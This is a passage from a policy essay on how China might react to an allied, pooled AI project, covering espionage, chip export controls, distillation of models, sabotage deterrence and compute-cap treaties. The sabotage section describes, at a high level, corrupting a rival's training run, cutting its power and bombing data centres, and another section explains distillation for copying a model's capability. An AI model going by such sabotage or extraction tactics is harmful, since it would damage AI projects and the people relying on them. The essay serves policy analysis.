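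Su's group also stole data on the C-17 transport aircraft and the F-22 fighter. The United States developed the F-22 without partners and never exported it, so China seems to have wanted the designs of advanced American aircraft whether or not allies had helped to pay for them.

Including allies in joint programmes gave spies more places to look. In 2016 a hacker broke into an Australian aerospace company with about 50 employees and took some 30 gigabytes of data, including material on the F-35 and the P-8A. The company had left default passwords on systems connected to the internet. The data was commercially sensitive but not classified, and Australia did not publicly blame any government. An AI project with suppliers in nine countries would have many small companies like this one. It could reduce the danger by not giving them the model's weights, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to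 share the designs of parts it wants others to make.

China's stealth fighters probably benefited from stolen data, and one of them looks a lot like the F-35. But Chinese engineers still needed many years to develop the engines, materials and software.

### Reactions to capability and reactions to pooling

China has reacted most strongly to what its rivals could do, or to what they stopped it from doing. AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. The Chinese investor Kai-Fu Lee later called this China's "Sputnik moment", and the government published its national AI plan two months after the last match. AlphaGo prompted this response even though a single American-owned company, rather than an alliance, had built it.

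China's response to restrictions on chips comes closest to showing how a rival reacts when allies act together. The United States limited sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own controls the next year. The Dutch government announced its rules on 30 June 2023. Three days later, China said that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, would need licences. In May 2024 it created a fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for its chip industry. DW reports that Chinese companies also adapted by turning to open models built on "good enough" technology.

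China might have responded similarly if the United States had blocked the sales alone, but it would have had less to respond to, because the restrictions needed Dutch and Japanese controls to work. An allied AI project would probably include such restrictions, since under Belfield's plan the best chips would eventually be sold to the project first. Beijing would then face a stronger opponent and tighter restrictions at the same time, and outsiders would struggle to tell which it was reacting to.

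A rival bloc can also respond to a stronger model by distilling it, which means training its own model on the stronger one's answers. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 of doing this on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and often legal, although some American companies forbid customers to use it to build competing models. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

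A rival bloc needs only an account to distil a model, and does not have to steal the weights. A joint project's model would be easy to distil if it were offered to the public in nine countries, and much harder if it served only governments. Restricting it to governments would protect more of the lead, but would give up the civil benefits that would persuade many members to pay.

China has not publicly set up its own pooled military AI programme in response to AUKUS or the American companies. Its AI partnerships are broad and mostly civilian. In 2024 it sponsored a United Nations resolution on helping poorer countries to develop AI, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai. Chinese companies also give away model weights, which, as Axios notes, governments can adapt and run on their own systems. If the allies closed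 their programme to other countries, China could offer those countries free models. This would cost China little and might win it more support than a joint laboratory would.

It is unclear whether China is racing at all. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the government's main AI strategy does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. Its five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the government will "explore development paths" for general AI. The article found no concerted effort to pool China's computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI would need. This is fairly good evidence about official policy, but military plans may be secret, and Moonshot's progress shows how much private companies can do without such an effort.

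The case for alarm is stronger if China isn't yet racing. A government already moving as fast as its chips allow can't speed up in response to an allied project, but one that has been treating AI as an ordinary industrial technology could still merge its laboratories and spend heavily on them. A project that openly served the defence of China's rivals might persuade it to do so. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just after the United States published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

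On this evidence, pooling by itself would probably alarm China less than a large jump in American capability, whoever achieved it. But pooling is meant to produce such a jump, and it would probably come with tighter restrictions on chips. Having allies in the project seems likely to have little effect of its own, unless the membership of a particular ally, such as Japan or Taiwan, drew the project into another dispute.

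### Threats of sabotage

Belfield thinks a rival that couldn't win the race would have three choices. It could accept American dominance, make an agreement or try to force the United States to stop. Force could begin with sanctions and cyberattacks and end with a blockade or an attack on data centres.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on this threat. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting it gain a decisive advantage. It might corrupt a training run, then attack the data centre's power supply, and bomb the site if nothing else worked. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction" and believe that it already restrains both sides. They therefore oppose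 a secret American crash programme, which they expect China to detect and try to stop.

Critics question whether these threats would deter anyone. The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected to the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and everyone can tell when one has happened. To carry out these threats, a government would have to strike first, perhaps against a nuclear power, because of what a computer might soon be able to do. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that rivals might be unable to see how advanced a project was, so they could attack too late or for no reason. Much progress in AI comes from better methods, which don't show up in satellite photographs.

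Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, which was probably American and Israeli, destroyed about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and Iran soon had more than before. But a delay of a few months would matter much more in AI than it did in Iran, because the present lead is so short. The threat of sabotage could also work as a deterrent, since even a modest chance of losing a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars might persuade a government to slow down.

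Pooling would raise some risks of attack and lower others. Belfield would put the project's main cluster in one place, which gives an attacker a single target instead of several. But an open attack on a project owned by many NATO members could bring the whole alliance into a war, so China would have good reason not to attack openly. It would be more likely to use deniable cyberattacks, or to bribe or threaten someone who worked for the project, and a joint project would have more of those people, in more countries.

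### Whether the two blocs could agree on limits

The last phase of Belfield's plan is an agreement with the adversary. He rules out letting China join because of the risk of theft, but thinks the project could become the main place for checking that both sides kept their promises. If the allies put nearly all their large training runs into one project, inspectors would have fewer sites to watch. He also argues that the more the members invested in it, the less likely any of them would be to hide another cluster of the same size.

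That would offer some reassurance about frontier training, but not about the smaller military systems that members could build from a finished model, and Chinese generals might fear those most.

A single project would simplify negotiations in one respect, since China would deal with one organisation instead of several governments and companies. But the members would first have to agree among themselves. If major decisions required the consent of six of the nine founders, as in Forethought's main plan, four founders could block a deal that the United States and China both wanted.

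Finke considers an agreement between NATO's members and China that would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model. The signatories would raise the cap in stages as AI became safer, but they would have to decide when it was safe enough. A fixed date would be easy to check but wouldn't show whether AI was safe. The judgement of a council of experts would be a better guide, but governments might disagree with it and resent having to follow it. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. Signatories could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

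Under Finke's proposal, signatories would have to give four months' notice before leaving the agreement. This is meant for a case where a state outside the agreement starts building a data centre large enough to draw level with the leading signatories. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken around four months, so a signatory that gave notice at once should still have time to stay ahead. Of 86 international agreements, more than a quarter have notice periods of four months or less. Under the naval treaty of 1922, Japan had to wait two years after announcing its withdrawal before it could build freely. Two years is a reasonable time to respond to a new battleship, but far too long for an AI developer when a rival outside the agreement is catching up.

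The size of the lead affects who would sign. Finke suggests that a state with a large lead could insist on conditions that measured actual danger, even if they were harder to verify. But a bloc that is far ahead may see no need for limits, and its rival may suspect that the cap is meant to keep it behind. When the two are nearly level, both have more to gain from stopping together and more to lose if the other cheats.

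Rivals can reach narrower agreements without a joint project. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise didn't stop either side from doing anything it wanted to do, and it is hard to verify, so it is weak evidence that they would accept a cap on training. The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty is better evidence, because each side gave up something it had asked for. But the United States got that bargain by abandoning a joint fleet that was already failing, and the members of a successful AI project would be much less willing to give it up for a similar deal.
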